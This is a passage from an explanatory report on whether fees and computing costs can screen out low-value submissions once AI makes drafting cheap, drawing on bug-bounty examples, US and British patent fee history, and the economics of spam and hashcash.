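# Using fees and compute costs as screening mechanisms in AI governance

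## What must be true for a fee to separate good uses from bad ones?

A cost barrier is a fee, or a burden such as a required amount of computation, that an institution attaches to an activity so that people give it up when it is worth little to them. For example, some journals charge authors for each submission, and some patent offices charge owners at intervals to keep a patent in force. Such barriers have become a subject in AI governance because the effort of writing used to discourage low-value submissions without anyone planning it. A manuscript took months to write and a court filing took days, so editors and clerks received only what people were willing to spend that time on. AI systems now do much of that work, submissions of many kinds have risen, and institutions are considering charges to replace the lost effort. Similar proposals cover AI agents (AI systems that take actions,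 such as browsing or buying, on someone's behalf) and developers who register an AI model.

The effort of producing a polished document used to limit how many people sent, and it also let recipients infer that the sender was serious. AI has removed both the limit and the basis for that inference. *Cheaper Production Makes Verification Expensive*, a newsletter essay from Capital Gains, points out that readers still give credit to formats that once took a lot of work to produce, even though a nonsensical research paper written by AI also arrives as a neatly typeset PDF.

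In economics, screening means setting terms so that people's choices reveal something the institution cannot observe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes how this works in insurance. An insurer cannot see which customers are likely to have accidents, so it offers full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a lower one. High-risk customers choose full cover because they expect to need it, and that choice reveals their risk. A screening fee is a cruder version with only one price. An institution sets the fee to discourage some participants, and those who leave show that the activity was not worth the fee to them.

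Whether a barrier drives away the right people depends on an activity's marginal cost, private value and social value. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of the activity, such as sending one more message. Private value is what the activity is worth to the person doing it, and social value is what it is worth to everyone affected, including that person. Institutions care about social value, but people decide whether to pay based on private value. Where the two differ, harmful activity gets through, or the barrier keeps out a worthwhile participant, which is called wrongful exclusion.

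### The participation rule

Most of the reasoning about fees fits into one inequality. A person acts when

*p* · *v* ≥ *c* + *f*

where *p* is the chance of success, *v* the prize, *c* the person's own marginal cost and *f* the fee. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, derives a fuller version for academic journals, in which waiting time eats into the prize and the prize itself is only the gain over publishing at the next journal down the ranking. The decision has the same form: the author submits when the attempt is worth at least the fee.

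Suppose a software company pays $500 for a report of a genuine security flaw. A careful finder spends $100 worth of time on testing and has a 30 per cent chance of earning the reward. The expected reward is $150, so the careful finder gains $50 on average. A careless finder guesses from suspicious-looking code and has a 1 per cent chance, which makes the expected reward $5. Writing up the guess takes $40 worth of time, so the careless finder would lose $35 on average and doesn't report, even without a rule against such reports.

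Now an AI system writes the careless report for five cents. The guess is no better than before, but each report now earns an expected $4.95, and the finder can submit as many as they like. A thousand reports cost $50 to write, win about ten prizes worth $5,000 in total, and leave the company with roughly 990 worthless documents to read. Any fee between $4.95 and $50 per report separates the two finders, because the careless one would lose money on average and the careful one would still expect to profit.

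| Finder | Expected prize | Own cost | Highest fee the finder would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| Careless, before AI | $5 | $40 | None (loses $35 without a fee) |
| Careless, with AI | $5 | $0.05 | $4.95 |
| Careless, with AI that also triples the chance of success | $15 | $0.05 | $14.95 |

The range between the two limits resembles one in Michael Spence's model of education as a signal, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes. In that model, employers pay more to workers above some level of schooling, and schooling costs productive workers less. The required level must be low enough that productive workers find it worth reaching and high enough that unproductive workers don't. Spence's two groups face different costs, however. A fee is the same number of dollars for everyone, so it can sort people only by what they expect to gain. In the flaw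 example, the finders' expected gains differ only because the company checks reports. If it accepted reports at random, both finders would have the same chance of the prize, and the careful one, who has higher costs, would leave first. A fee can spare reviewers some work, but it depends on their review being reasonably accurate.

### Screening fees, cost-recovery fees and taxes on harm

The example so far leaves out the company's cost of checking reports. Suppose checking one takes $60 of an engineer's time, and finding a genuine flaw is worth $1,000 to the company and its customers together. The prize only moves money from one party to another, so it doesn't change the social value. A careful report then has an expected social value of $140 ($300 from flaws found, minus $60 for checking and $100 for testing), compared with about -$50 for a careless one.

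A cost-recovery fee, which pays for running a service or a regulator, would be $60 here. Government charges are often set this way. The White House's *Circular 025* (2017), the US rule on user charges, calls for a charge that recovers the government's full cost when a service gives an identifiable recipient a special benefit. Such a fee also screens users. *Federal User Fees* (2008), a design guide from the US Government Accountability Office, notes that charging beneficiaries for a service constrains demand and reveals how much they value it. But the agency's costs determine the amount, and they may be unrelated to the range of fees that separates good users from bad. At $60, the company would recover its costs on each report but lose the careful finder, who leaves when the fee exceeds $50.

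Economists call a tax equal to the harm done to others a Pigou tax. The careless report leaves everyone except its sender $55 worse off, which is the $60 spent on checking minus $5 for the small chance that the company gets a $1,000 flaw for $500. The careful report leaves others $90 better off, so the same principle would call for a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* applies this reasoning to medicines, where policymakers might charge drug companies less than the full cost of reviewing an application because new drugs can benefit the wider public. But the software company cannot tell which reports to tax and which to subsidize until it has checked them, and a flat $55 charge would again drive out the careful finder. Setting a screening fee takes less knowledge, because the company only has to find an amount between the two finders' limits.

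### How AI moves the range

Suppose the company charges $10. The careless finder then buys a better AI system, which raises the chance of winning from 1 to 3 per cent. The expected prize is now $15 against $10.05 in costs, so the careless finder starts submitting reports again, at an expected profit of $4.95 each, the same as before the fee. A $20 fee would still deter them. But if their success rate rose to just above 10 per cent, they could afford as much as the careful finder, and no fee would separate the two. AI may also help the careful finder. If testing cost $20 instead of $100, the highest fee that person would pay would rise from $50 to $130, giving the company a wider range of fees to choose from. The company can't observe the lowest fee that deters careless finders or the highest that careful ones will pay, so it has to keep estimating both.

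Whether the returning reports are a problem depends on why they win more often. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) model reviewers who respond to both the substance of a submission and its presentation. If the AI system finds more real flaws, each report gains social value, and it repays the cost of checking once the win rate is just above 6 per cent. The company should then want those reports. If the system only makes bad reports more convincing, the company pays prizes for flaws that do not exist, and raising the fee addresses this only indirectly. Bichler and Gopal find that lowering the cost of presentation can make a harmless review process harmful even if reviewers behave as before. Asking for evidence that is hard to imitate addresses the problem directly. In the model of *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), once hard evidence alone deters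 imitators, able people no longer have to spend money on polish to stand out. The software company could ask for a script that triggers the flaw on a test machine.

The timing of payment matters as much as the amount. Fourie shows that a fee due only on acceptance adds no fixed cost to each attempt. If the company deducted its fee from the prize, the careless finder would keep sending reports until the deduction passed $495, because almost all of those reports fail and incur no fee. The careful finder would quit at about $167. No deduction would deter the careless finder while keeping the careful one, whereas an upfront $10 fee did so easily at the original odds.

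An institution can also demand computation instead of money. Proof of work is evidence that a sender has used computation to solve a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. In the participation rule, a puzzle that costs $10 to solve works like a $10 fee, except that nobody receives the $10. Economists call such burdens ordeals, a category that also includes queues and long forms. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) gives two tests for adding an ordeal where a government can already use a tax. The ordeal must sort people in the right direction, and it must make the tax sort people better than it would alone. A puzzle that costs both finders the same fails the second test, because the company could charge a $10 fee instead and spend the money on engineers.

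### Three conditions

The example works because its numbers satisfy three conditions that real institutions cannot take for granted:

- Private value must rise with social value, so that the people willing to pay most are the ones whose activity others want.
- Willingness to pay must vary more with what the activity is worth to people than with how much money they have.
- The charge must be hard to evade or pass on to others.

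**Private and social value.** Fourie states the requirement formally for journals. A fee favours the manuscripts whose authors privately value the attempt most, and these are the best manuscripts only if expected quality increases with that private value. The software company created such a link by paying only for genuine flaws. That link fails for an attacker who sends a report with a malicious attachment, gains $1,000 from the data on the reviewer's machine and causes $100,000 of harm. At a fee of $10, the attacker still keeps $990. If the company raises the fee, the careful finder stops submitting at $50 but the attacker continues until $1,000, so between those amounts only attackers submit reports. A tax of $100,000 would deter the attack, but a company that could recognise the report well enough to tax it would delete it instead. Fees are suited to activity that is worth little to the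 person doing it, and a great deal of harmful activity is lucrative.

The link can also fail when nobody wants to do harm. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who sees applicants' credentials but must infer their other qualities from materials such as cover letters. Applicants can inflate these materials at a cost that depends on how much they exaggerate and how skilled they are at it. The model assumes that, among applicants with equal credentials, this skill is unrelated to ability to do the job. As the skill becomes more unequal, a strong letter comes to reflect skill at exaggerating as much as real quality, and the best hiring rule for society approaches hiring by credentials alone. The result depends on that assumption, and Qian and Yu themselves cite evidence that AI assistance helps weaker writers most. Still, it shows that a costly hurdle can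 stop separating good applicants from bad ones, even when the bad ones are no keener, if the cost of clearing it varies enough for irrelevant reasons.

**Value and wealth.** Imagine two careful finders with the same skill, a salaried engineer and a student with little cash. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, captures the difference by multiplying the fee by a personal sensitivity. If a dollar paid upfront weighs on the student like three, a $20 fee weighs like $60, more than the $50 that a report is worth after costs. The student leaves and the engineer stays. (The prize may mean more to the student too, but the fee is certain and comes first, while the prize arrives three times in ten.)

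Lawford also shows that this problem gets worse as manuscripts become easier to produce. Each author has more to submit, so a journal must raise its fee to keep submissions steady. Suppose a journal uses a fee to hold submissions to an average of two per author, and half the authors are twice as sensitive to fees as the rest. Under Lawford's assumptions, once every author has eight manuscripts ready, the fee shuts out the more sensitive half entirely, including their best work.

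*Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (Weitzman, 1977) works out when a price beats an equal ration at getting a scarce good to those who need it most. Each person in the model buys an amount *A* − *BλP* + *ε*, where *P* is the price, *ε* is the person's need, *λ* is the importance of an extra dollar to that person, and *A* and *B* are constants. Each system's error is the average squared gap between what people receive and what they would buy if everyone had the same income. Under an equal ration, people receive the same amount whatever their need, so the error is the variance of *ε*. Under a price, what people buy depends on their money as well as their need, and the error is *B*²*P*² times the variance of *λ*. The price therefore does better when needs differ widely and incomes are fairly equal. Because this error grows with the square of the price, a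 higher price gives wealth more influence over who gets the good, other things equal. This is a problem for an institution that keeps raising its fee to stay ahead of AI.

Replacing fees with waiting times changes who is disadvantaged but does not solve the problem. *Equitable screening* (Tokarski, 2024) considers a government that wants equally deserving people to receive equal amounts of a good such as a vaccine. A poor person in bad health may offer less for it than a rich person in good health, while waiting is a greater burden for the rich. In this model, payments alone cannot sort people without violating the equality requirement, and waiting alone can do so only in rare special cases. Letting people pay more to wait less can sort them while meeting the requirement, because it combines a burden that is lighter for the rich with one that is lighter for the poor.

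**Evasion and shifting.** A charge per report gives people a reason to put more into each report. If the company pays for every genuine flaw, a careless finder who packs eleven guesses into one document expects $55 in prizes for 55 cents of AI use, and can afford any fee that a careful finder with a single flaw can. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes the same response to limits on the number of submissions. Applicants who cannot send more submissions put more into each one, and those using AI are no longer held back by the effort of writing. This shift should happen slowly for work that involves fieldwork or clinical trials, and almost immediately for patent specifications, manuscripts and legal briefs, which consist entirely of information. The company could charge per claimed flaw instead, but this would lead to arguments about what counts as one flaw.

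People can also avoid the fee without changing the report. If the company waives the fee on a person's first report to spare newcomers, the careless finder can open a thousand accounts. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many to escape per-person limits. If an employer or university reimburses the fee, the person deciding whether to submit ends up paying nothing.

A fee can also shift the burden to another institution. Fourie models a manuscript that is submitted to up to five journals in order of rank. If authors try again after half of their rejections, they make 1.94 attempts on average, and if they always try again and never succeed, they make five. A fee at one journal reduces referees' total work only when authors stop submitting, try fewer journals or move to journals that need fewer referee reports per paper. A careless finder whom a $10 fee drives away may send the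 same thousand reports to a company that charges nothing, whose engineers will have to read them.

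## Do patent fees remove low-value patents?

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years from filing, in return for publishing how the invention works. Governments have charged for patents for well over a century, and have sometimes changed the fees sharply enough for economists to see which applicants stopped applying and which started. Patents also avoid a problem that the software company had with flaw reports, because an inventor who wants protection in the United States has to apply there. A higher US fee therefore doesn't send applications to a cheaper office.

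### What a US patent costs

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) charges in stages. Under the fee schedule from USPTO (2025), which took effect in January of that year, an applicant without a discount pays $2,000 at the start: $350 for filing, $770 for a search of earlier inventions and $880 for examination. If the examiner approves the application, issuing the patent costs another $1,290. Renewal fees of $2,150, $4,040 and $8,280 are due 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after the grant. An owner who misses a date can still pay within six months, with a $540 surcharge. Obtaining a patent and keeping it for its full term costs $17,760 in official fees, and more than four-fifths of that comes after the grant.

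Small businesses, universities and individuals pay 40 per cent of these amounts. "Micro entities", which must also meet conditions such as limits on income and earlier applications, pay 20 per cent.

By law, the office may collect only enough to cover the total cost of its patent work, but it can set any single fee above or below the cost of that service. According to the rule that introduced the current schedule (USPTO, 2024), it keeps entry fees below cost and renewal fees above cost to encourage innovation. Renewals bring in about half of its patent income and make up for the money it loses on examining applications. The schedule therefore puts more pressure on owners to let their patents lapse than on applicants to give up their applications.

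### When an owner stops paying

In the 1980s the economists Ariel Pakes and Mark Schankerman worked out what renewal decisions reveal about the value of patents. In their approach, an owner renews when

*r* + *o* ≥ *f*

where *r* is what the patent will earn this year, *f* is the renewal fee and *o* is the value of keeping the option to renew again later. Drafting and research costs do not appear, because the owner has already spent that money.

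Suppose a patent office charges an annual fee, as many do, of $100 + $50*t* in year *t*, starting from year 0, and a patent's returns fall by 20 per cent a year as the technology ages. An owner who knows this in advance will stop paying in the first year that the fee exceeds the return. The option to renew later is then worth nothing, because the return will keep falling and the fee will keep rising.

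| Year | Fee | Return on a patent first earning $1,000 | Return on a patent first earning $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $300 | $410 | $1,638 |
| 5 | $350 | $328 (lapses) | $1,311 |
| 8 | $500 | – | $671 |
| 9 | $550 | – | $537 (lapses) |

The weaker patent lapses in year 5 and the stronger one in year 9. An economist who sees only the lapse dates can work backwards to a range for each patent's initial earnings, which the patent office could not have observed directly. Under these assumptions, any patent that lapses in year 5 must have started out earning between $732 and $1,068 a year.

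The owner of the weaker patent pays $1,000 in fees before letting it lapse. If the office had charged that $1,000 at the start instead, the owner would still have applied, since the patent earns more than $3,000 in its first five years. But the patent would have stayed in force for its whole term, because a lapse would no longer save any money.

The option matters when returns can rise as well as fall. In year 5 the weaker patent earns $22 less than its $350 fee. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new product will make it worth $1,000 in year 6, when the fee is $400. That chance is worth $60 (a tenth of $600), before counting interest or later years. This is more than the $22 loss, so the owner renews. A lapse in year 5 therefore suggests that the owner no longer expects much from the patent.

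Owners know far more at renewal than at filing. Companies often apply early in a project, before they know whether the product will work, customers will buy it or competitors will find another way to do the same thing. They also don't know which claims the examiner will allow. Schankerman and Schuett (2020), in *Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare*, note that earlier research on renewals suggests that owners learn most of this within a few years, before the larger fees fall due. They assume that 43 per cent of inventions become obsolete during the patent's life. An application fee can't single out those inventions, because nobody yet knows which ones they are.

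Renewal fees do remove patents that earn their owners little. About one in six US patents applied for in the early 1980s lapsed at the first renewal date, according to a working paper by de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2014, revised 2016). Patents in their data lasted an average of 10.7 years after the grant, out of a possible 17 at the time.

### The US fee rise of 1982

Whether fees improve patent quality is harder to establish. The best evidence from the United States comes from the largest fee increase in the patent office's history, which took effect on October 1, 1982. Congress raised fees because inflation had eroded the office's income, so the timing was unrelated to patent quality. The official cost of obtaining a patent rose from about $239 to $800, and new renewal fees brought the cost of a full term to $3,200.

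Applicants reacted at once, rushing to file in September, and filings dropped in October. Yearly filings fell 17 per cent, from 116,052 in 1982 to 96,847 in 1983, while industry's research spending kept growing.

A fall in applications does not show that the missing ones were poor. To test whether fees discourage weak applications, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe compared US applicants with foreign ones in *Are patent fees effective at weeding out low-quality patents?* (2018). A foreign company that wanted a US patent had usually already paid for an application at home, and perhaps for a translation, so the rise in US fees added proportionately less to its total bill. If higher fees discourage weak applications, US companies' patents should have improved in quality more than foreign companies' patents. Most other changes in technology or in the patent office's practice would have affected both groups.

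The working paper's comparison covers 107,490 patents that large US and foreign companies applied for between January 1981 and June 1984. It leaves out the month on either side of the fee increase so that the September rush wouldn't distort the result. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe used four indicators: how often later patents cited each one, how many separate inventions it claimed, how many countries the owner sought protection in, and how many times the owner renewed it. They treated the first two as signs of both technical quality and economic value, and the last two as signs of value alone. They then measured how many patents applied for after the increase fell below the quality level that had marked off the worst tenth of US companies' patents before it.

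In the published version, the increase filtered out about 10 per cent of the patents in that lowest tenth. The effect was concentrated in firms with more than 20 patents. The estimate was 16–17 per cent in an early version (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2015) and 14 per cent in the 2016 revision. The early version also found that the response weakened as firms' portfolios grew, the reverse of the published finding. The published figures are the ones to use, but a result that changed this much between drafts is probably sensitive to how one measures quality.

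Even the highest of these estimates, ten per cent of the lowest tenth, amounts to only about one patent in a hundred. About nine in ten of the weakest patents remained, although the official cost of obtaining a patent had more than tripled. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because foreign applicants also faced higher fees and may have dropped some weak applications. The data also contain only granted patents, because the office did not publish rejected applications at the time. If the fee discouraged applications that examiners would have rejected anyway, the study could not detect the examiners' time this saved.

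The 2016 revision also suggests that the fee was better at removing low-value patents than low-quality ones. The reduction in low-value patents was still clear across the bottom fifth, while the reduction in low-quality patents faded beyond the bottom tenth. Quality and value were only loosely related in these data, with a correlation of 0.35. The participation rule predicts this pattern. An applicant may stay away because the examiner will probably refuse the application or because the patent would earn little even if granted, and only the first reason has much to do with quality.

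De Rassenfosse and Jaffe excluded the smallest applicants because Congress had given them a 50 per cent discount, which would have distorted the comparison. They warn against applying the 1982 estimates directly to the present, since companies now use patents more often as bargaining tools against one another.

### Britain's fee cut of 1883

A British act of 1883 cut the patent filing fee by 84 per cent, from £25 (about $4,900 in today's money) to £4, starting in 1884. If the old fee had mainly kept out worthless inventions, most of the additional patents should have been worthless.

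*The Effect of Application Fees on Entry into Patenting* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2025) summarises a study of the reform by the economic historian Tom Nicholas. Patenting rose 2.5-fold. Companies and independent inventors responded to a similar degree, and the mix of industries hardly changed. Nicholas found no increase in innovation and concluded that inventors had begun to patent work they would previously have done without a patent. The economist Alice Kügler, who examined the same reform, found that the number of high-quality patents also rose.

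Both findings could be correct. If people patented good inventions after 1884 that they had previously used without protection, the number of high-quality patents would rise even if people invented no more than before. It is still disputed whether cheaper patents also led people to invent more. Kügler's result is the bigger problem for screening, because it means that the £25 fee had been excluding good inventions along with poor ones. Lack of money seems not to have been the main reason. If it had been, independent inventors should have responded more strongly than companies to the lower fee, and Nicholas did not find that.

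The British response was also large by modern standards. Most recent studies find that a 10 per cent rise in filing fees reduces applications by about 3 per cent. At that rate, an 84 per cent cut would have raised patenting by about 70 per cent, rather than the actual 150 per cent. One possible reason is that the old British fee was more than double what a US applicant pays today at filing. A fee that high can exclude many people who would find a patent well worth having at a lower price.

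### Discounts for small applicants

If fees kept good inventors out of the US system today, lowering them for small applicants should bring in newcomers. The 2025 study by de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, which the USPTO funded, looked for this effect around three fee changes:

- In December 2004, the standard entry fee rose from $790 to $1,000, and the small-applicant fee rose from $395 to $425.
- In March 2013, the standard fee rose from $1,260 to $1,600. The new micro rate gave the smallest applicants a $400 fee, compared with the $533 they had paid before.
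- In December 2022, the small-applicant fee fell from $830 to $664 and the micro fee from $455 to $364, while the standard fee stayed the same.

The main difficulty was identifying new applicants. Company names are spelled in many ways in the records, and subsidiaries file under their own names, so de Rassenfosse and Jaffe trained a machine-learning model to match them. They counted an applicant as new if it had not filed for three years, or five in a stricter version. They then compared the number of new applicants in the months before and after each change.

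None of the changes had a significant lasting effect on entry. Newcomers became scarcer a few weeks after the 2004 increase, but this was around New Year, and the same dip appeared a year later. In 2013 newcomers rushed to file just before the increase, mostly because the United States was about to start awarding patents to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. That change took effect three days before the new fees. The 2022 discount produced no detectable rise in newcomers, but this is the weakest of the three tests because the office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, so many from the months after the discount were still missing from the data.

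The likely reason is that the official fee is a small part of the bill. A patent attorney costs from several thousand to tens of thousands of dollars, while the 2022 discount saved a small business $166 on the fees to apply. First-time applicants may also not know that they have something to patent. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe tested only modest fee changes and say that a radical one might have an effect, as the British cut did. Within the range the USPTO has tried, fees do not seem to deter many newcomers, so they can't be deterring many poor applications from newcomers either.

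### Patents that pay their owners and harm others

Renewal fees lead owners to drop patents that are no longer worth the fee to them, but not patents that are profitable because they make other people worse off.

A patent lets its owner charge more than a competitive market would allow. Society accepts these higher prices to encourage inventions that nobody would otherwise have developed. If a company would have developed the invention anyway, the patent raises prices and brings nothing in return. Schankerman and Schuett's example is Amazon's patent on one-click shopping, which the USPTO granted in 1999. An appeals court found substantial questions about its validity, but Amazon settled with its competitor Barnes & Noble by licensing the patent, which ran to full term without a court resolving the matter. Renewal fees of a few thousand dollars would hardly make a company of Amazon's size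 give up such a patent.

Doubtful patents can earn money because challenging them in court is expensive. Schankerman and Schuett put the cost of a patent lawsuit at a minimum of about $622,000 for each side. Suppose the owner of a patent that would probably fail in court offers licences to ten companies for $100,000 each. Each company saves money by paying, even if it expects to win. The owner collects $1 million and can afford the $8,280 for the last renewal. Raising that fee to $50,000 would remove many valid patents with modest earnings, but not this one. A renewal fee on a registered AI model would fail in the same way if the model were both profitable and dangerous.

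The opposite mismatch also occurs. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe compare two medical advances of equal technical merit, one for a common disease and one for a rare disease. The patent on the second is worth less to its owner and is more likely to lapse. A lapse at the renewal stage does the public limited harm, because the invention already exists, the patent has disclosed how it works, and anyone may now use it. The harm falls mainly on future inventors in small markets, who can expect to earn less from their work. An application fee that stops the same inventor from filing is riskier, because the inventor may then keep the method secret or never develop it.

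### Fees, examination and courts

Schankerman and Schuett built a model to compare fees with other ways of stopping bad patents. They call a patent justified only if the inventor could not have recovered the cost of development without it. An unjustified patent may therefore cover a very valuable invention. Inventors know whether their patents are justified, but the patent office must try to find out by examining the application.

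Fees alone cannot separate patents that inventors need from those they don't. Suppose the patent office approves every application and a patent would add $10,000 to an inventor's profits. One inventor needs the patent because development costs $4,000 more than the invention would earn without it, so that inventor would pay at most $6,000 in fees. Another has already covered all development costs from ordinary sales and would pay up to $10,000. Any fee high enough to deter the second inventor would therefore also deter the first, who needs the patent.

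If examiners catch 47.8 per cent of unneeded applications, as Schankerman and Schuett estimate for the USPTO, the second inventor has a 52.2 per cent chance of success and will pay at most $5,220 upfront. A fee between $5,220 and $6,000 would then deter that inventor and keep the one who needs the patent. The fee works only if the office collects it before examination, because a fee due on approval, like Fourie's fee due on acceptance, costs a failed applicant nothing. Under its present fee schedule, the USPTO collects most of the money after the grant.

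To measure these effects in practice, Schankerman and Schuett chose values for their model that reproduce US data on grants, lawsuits, research spending and productivity. They estimate that 60 per cent of applications, and 44 per cent of granted patents, are for inventions that did not need a patent. They then simulated policy changes. Welfare in the table means the gains from innovation minus the costs of monopoly pricing, litigation and examination. The upfront cost includes $15,000 for drafting the application.

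| Policy | Unneeded applications caught | Upfront cost to applicant | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 47.8% | $16,300 | – |
| Collect all fees upfront | 47.8% | $22,200 | 0.0% |
| Same, with the extra income spent on examination | 55.2% | $22,200 | +0.8% |
| Double the examination budget per application | 61.8% | $25,000 | +1.5% |
| Triple the examination budget per application | 67.5% | $29,500 | +2.1% |
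| Best combination of fees and examination | 82.3% | $138,100 | +3.0% |
| Register every application without examination | 0% | $17,600 | –5.2% |

Charging all the fees upfront improves screening in theory, but its effect on welfare rounds to zero. It discourages only 0.6 per cent of unneeded applications, and those are the least valuable ones, which do little harm. Spending the same money on examiners does increase welfare. Fees affect welfare noticeably only when examination is very thorough, because weak applicants will then probably be rejected and so have much more to lose by paying upfront.

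Under the best combination, at $138,100 per application, inventors who need a patent file 48 per cent fewer applications. Most of the lost inventions are minor, so the value of innovation from this group falls by only about 7 per cent, and the savings elsewhere outweigh that loss. Tripling the examination budget achieves 70 per cent of the gain at about a fifth of the upfront cost.

Abolishing examination does worse than any other policy in the table, and worse than having no patents at all. Some legal scholars have suggested leaving more of the work to courts, arguing that few patents matter enough for anyone to fight over. Schankerman and Schuett's simulations assume that courts never make a mistake, yet most unneeded patents are never challenged. Only 17 per cent are valuable enough for a competitor to consider a challenge, and in about two-thirds of those cases the owner avoids one by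 offering a licence that costs less than suing, as in the $100,000 example. But Schankerman and Schuett estimate that the review board the USPTO set up under a 2011 law, where a challenge costs about $350,000, raises welfare by 0.8 per cent, almost entirely because the parties spend less on lawyers.

These figures depend on the model and may understate the effect of fees. In the model, a 10 per cent rise in the upfront cost reduces applications by 0.9 per cent, compared with 1.5 to 4.9 per cent in the studies that Schankerman and Schuett use as a check. The model's best policy also lies far outside the range of fees and examination budgets in their data. The comparison between modest fee changes and better examination is more reliable, and it agrees with the 1982 evidence that even a steep fee increase did not remove most of the weakest patents.

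### AI-drafted applications

The $15,000 drafting cost in this model is more than seven times the USPTO's current entry fee. It is a barrier to applying that no patent office set, and AI can lower it. If AI reduced the drafting cost to $1,000, the total cost of entry at today's fees would fall by 82 per cent, from $17,000 to $3,000. Britain's fee cut was about as large in percentage terms, though that figure covers only the official fee. To restore the old barrier, the USPTO would have to charge $16,000 upfront instead of $2,000.

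Total filings had not surged by late 2025. The USPTO's director testified that the office received about 475,233 new applications in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, 2 per cent more than the year before (Squires, 2026). The backlog of unexamined applications shrank from almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 at the end of that fiscal year. In April 2026, the office announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, its examiners were issuing more first decisions than it was receiving new applications (USPTO, 2026).

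These totals combine applications drafted with and without AI, so they cannot show whether AI has changed application quality. Applicants may also be using AI to write longer applications rather than more applications, as *Flow-by-Flow* would predict. The USPTO has some protection against this because it charges $200 for each claim beyond the twentieth and $450 for every 50 sheets beyond the first hundred. Charging per claim is practical here because applicants must number their claims.

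Cheap drafting would also make the discounts more important. A $1,600 saving on the entry fee is minor for a micro entity with a $15,000 legal bill, but it would be more than half the total cost if drafting cost $1,000. Discounts might then bring in the newcomers that de Rassenfosse and Jaffe could not find, but they would also give mass filers a stronger reason to pose as small inventors. The USPTO limits how many applications a micro entity can have filed, and anyone who falsely claims a discount in bad faith faces a fine of at least three times the unpaid amount.

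Cheaper drafting with AI affects renewal fees less than entry fees. By the first renewal date, the owner has already paid for drafting and compares the fee only with what the patent will earn from then on. A patent that was cheap to draft will still lapse if it earns almost nothing. But this happens at least three and a half years after the grant, when an examiner has already spent the time that an entry fee might have saved.

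## Why did charging for email, in money or computation, not stop spam?

Email has never had a barrier like the cost of drafting a patent application, which runs to thousands of dollars before any official fee. Once somebody has written an advertisement, emailing it to another million people costs almost nothing, and the result is spam, or unsolicited bulk email. Engineers have long proposed requiring senders to spend money or computing time on each message. Spam looked like an ideal target because each message earns so little.

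### What a spammer earns per message

Advertising by post costs at least $250 per thousand letters, so an advertiser has to choose recipients with some care. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reported that the going rate for spam was just under $80 per million messages, about 3,000 times cheaper per message.

The same study measured how much money spam brought in, using Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled by a remote operator). The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed the operator's instructions and changed the links in the spam that passed through them, so that anyone who clicked on an advertisement for an online pharmacy reached a harmless copy of the shop that could not take payment. In 26 days the botnet sent almost 350 million of these altered messages, and 28 people tried to buy something. Their orders would have totaled $2,731.88.

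That is revenue of $7.81 per million messages, or less than a thousandth of a cent each. In the participation rule, the chance of success *p* was about 8 in 100 million and the prize *v* was about $98. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message ($10 per million) would have exceeded the campaign's revenue, and a one-cent charge would have been about 1,280 times that revenue.

The market price of delivering the spam was ten times what the campaign earned, so Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy advertising themselves and paid nobody for delivery. They had altered about 1.5 per cent of the botnet, and they estimate that the whole of it could have sold $3.5 million of pharmacy goods a year. They also warn against applying their response rate to other spam, since 28 sales from one botnet are a small sample.

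Spam costs other people far more than it earns. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that it costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. The harm is about 100 times the revenue, and the worldwide ratio must be higher because the harm figure covers only the United States. Unlike a doubtful patent, which can earn its owner enough to pay almost any renewal fee, a message like Storm's earns so little that a charge far below the harm it does should be enough to stop it.

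### Paying with computation

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) was the first proposal to charge for email in computing time. Dwork and Naor rejected an ordinary fee because they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp. They suggested that the sender's computer solve a puzzle instead.

To solve one of Dwork and Naor's puzzles, the sender must find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a very large prime. The remainder comes from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so each email has its own puzzle. Finding the number takes about a thousand multiplications when the prime is 1,024 binary digits long, but checking it takes only one. In an example Dwork and Naor give, a puzzle takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check, which would limit a computer to 8,640 emails a day. Solving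 many puzzles at once must also take as much computation per puzzle as solving one, since a bulk mailer would otherwise need less computation per message than a private person.

Dwork and Naor planned for some senders to avoid solving puzzles themselves. People could list frequent correspondents whose mail they would accept without a solved puzzle. Conference organisers and other welcome bulk mailers could pay a trusted agent, who would use a secret shortcut to solve the puzzles with little computation. The payment was a screening fee, which Dwork and Naor suggested giving to the recipients.

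The best-known version has no central authority and no shortcut. Adam Back, who had not heard of the earlier proposal, announced hashcash in 1997 and described it more fully in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002). It works as follows:

1. The sender's program writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number.
2. It puts the line through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of ones and zeros of fixed length.
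3. If the string begins with enough zeros, the program attaches the line to the email. Otherwise it changes the number and tries again.
4. The recipient's program hashes the line once and counts the zeros. It also checks the address and the date, and that nobody has used the same line before.

Solving is slow because the slightest change to the line produces an unrelated string, so nobody knows a faster method than trying one number after another. If the recipient demands 20 zeros, each attempt has about a one in a million (2²⁰) chance of succeeding, and a computer that makes a million attempts per second will need about a second on average. Each additional zero doubles the average time, so 25 zeros would take about 34 seconds and 28 zeros about four and a half minutes, while checking the answer would still take a single hash.

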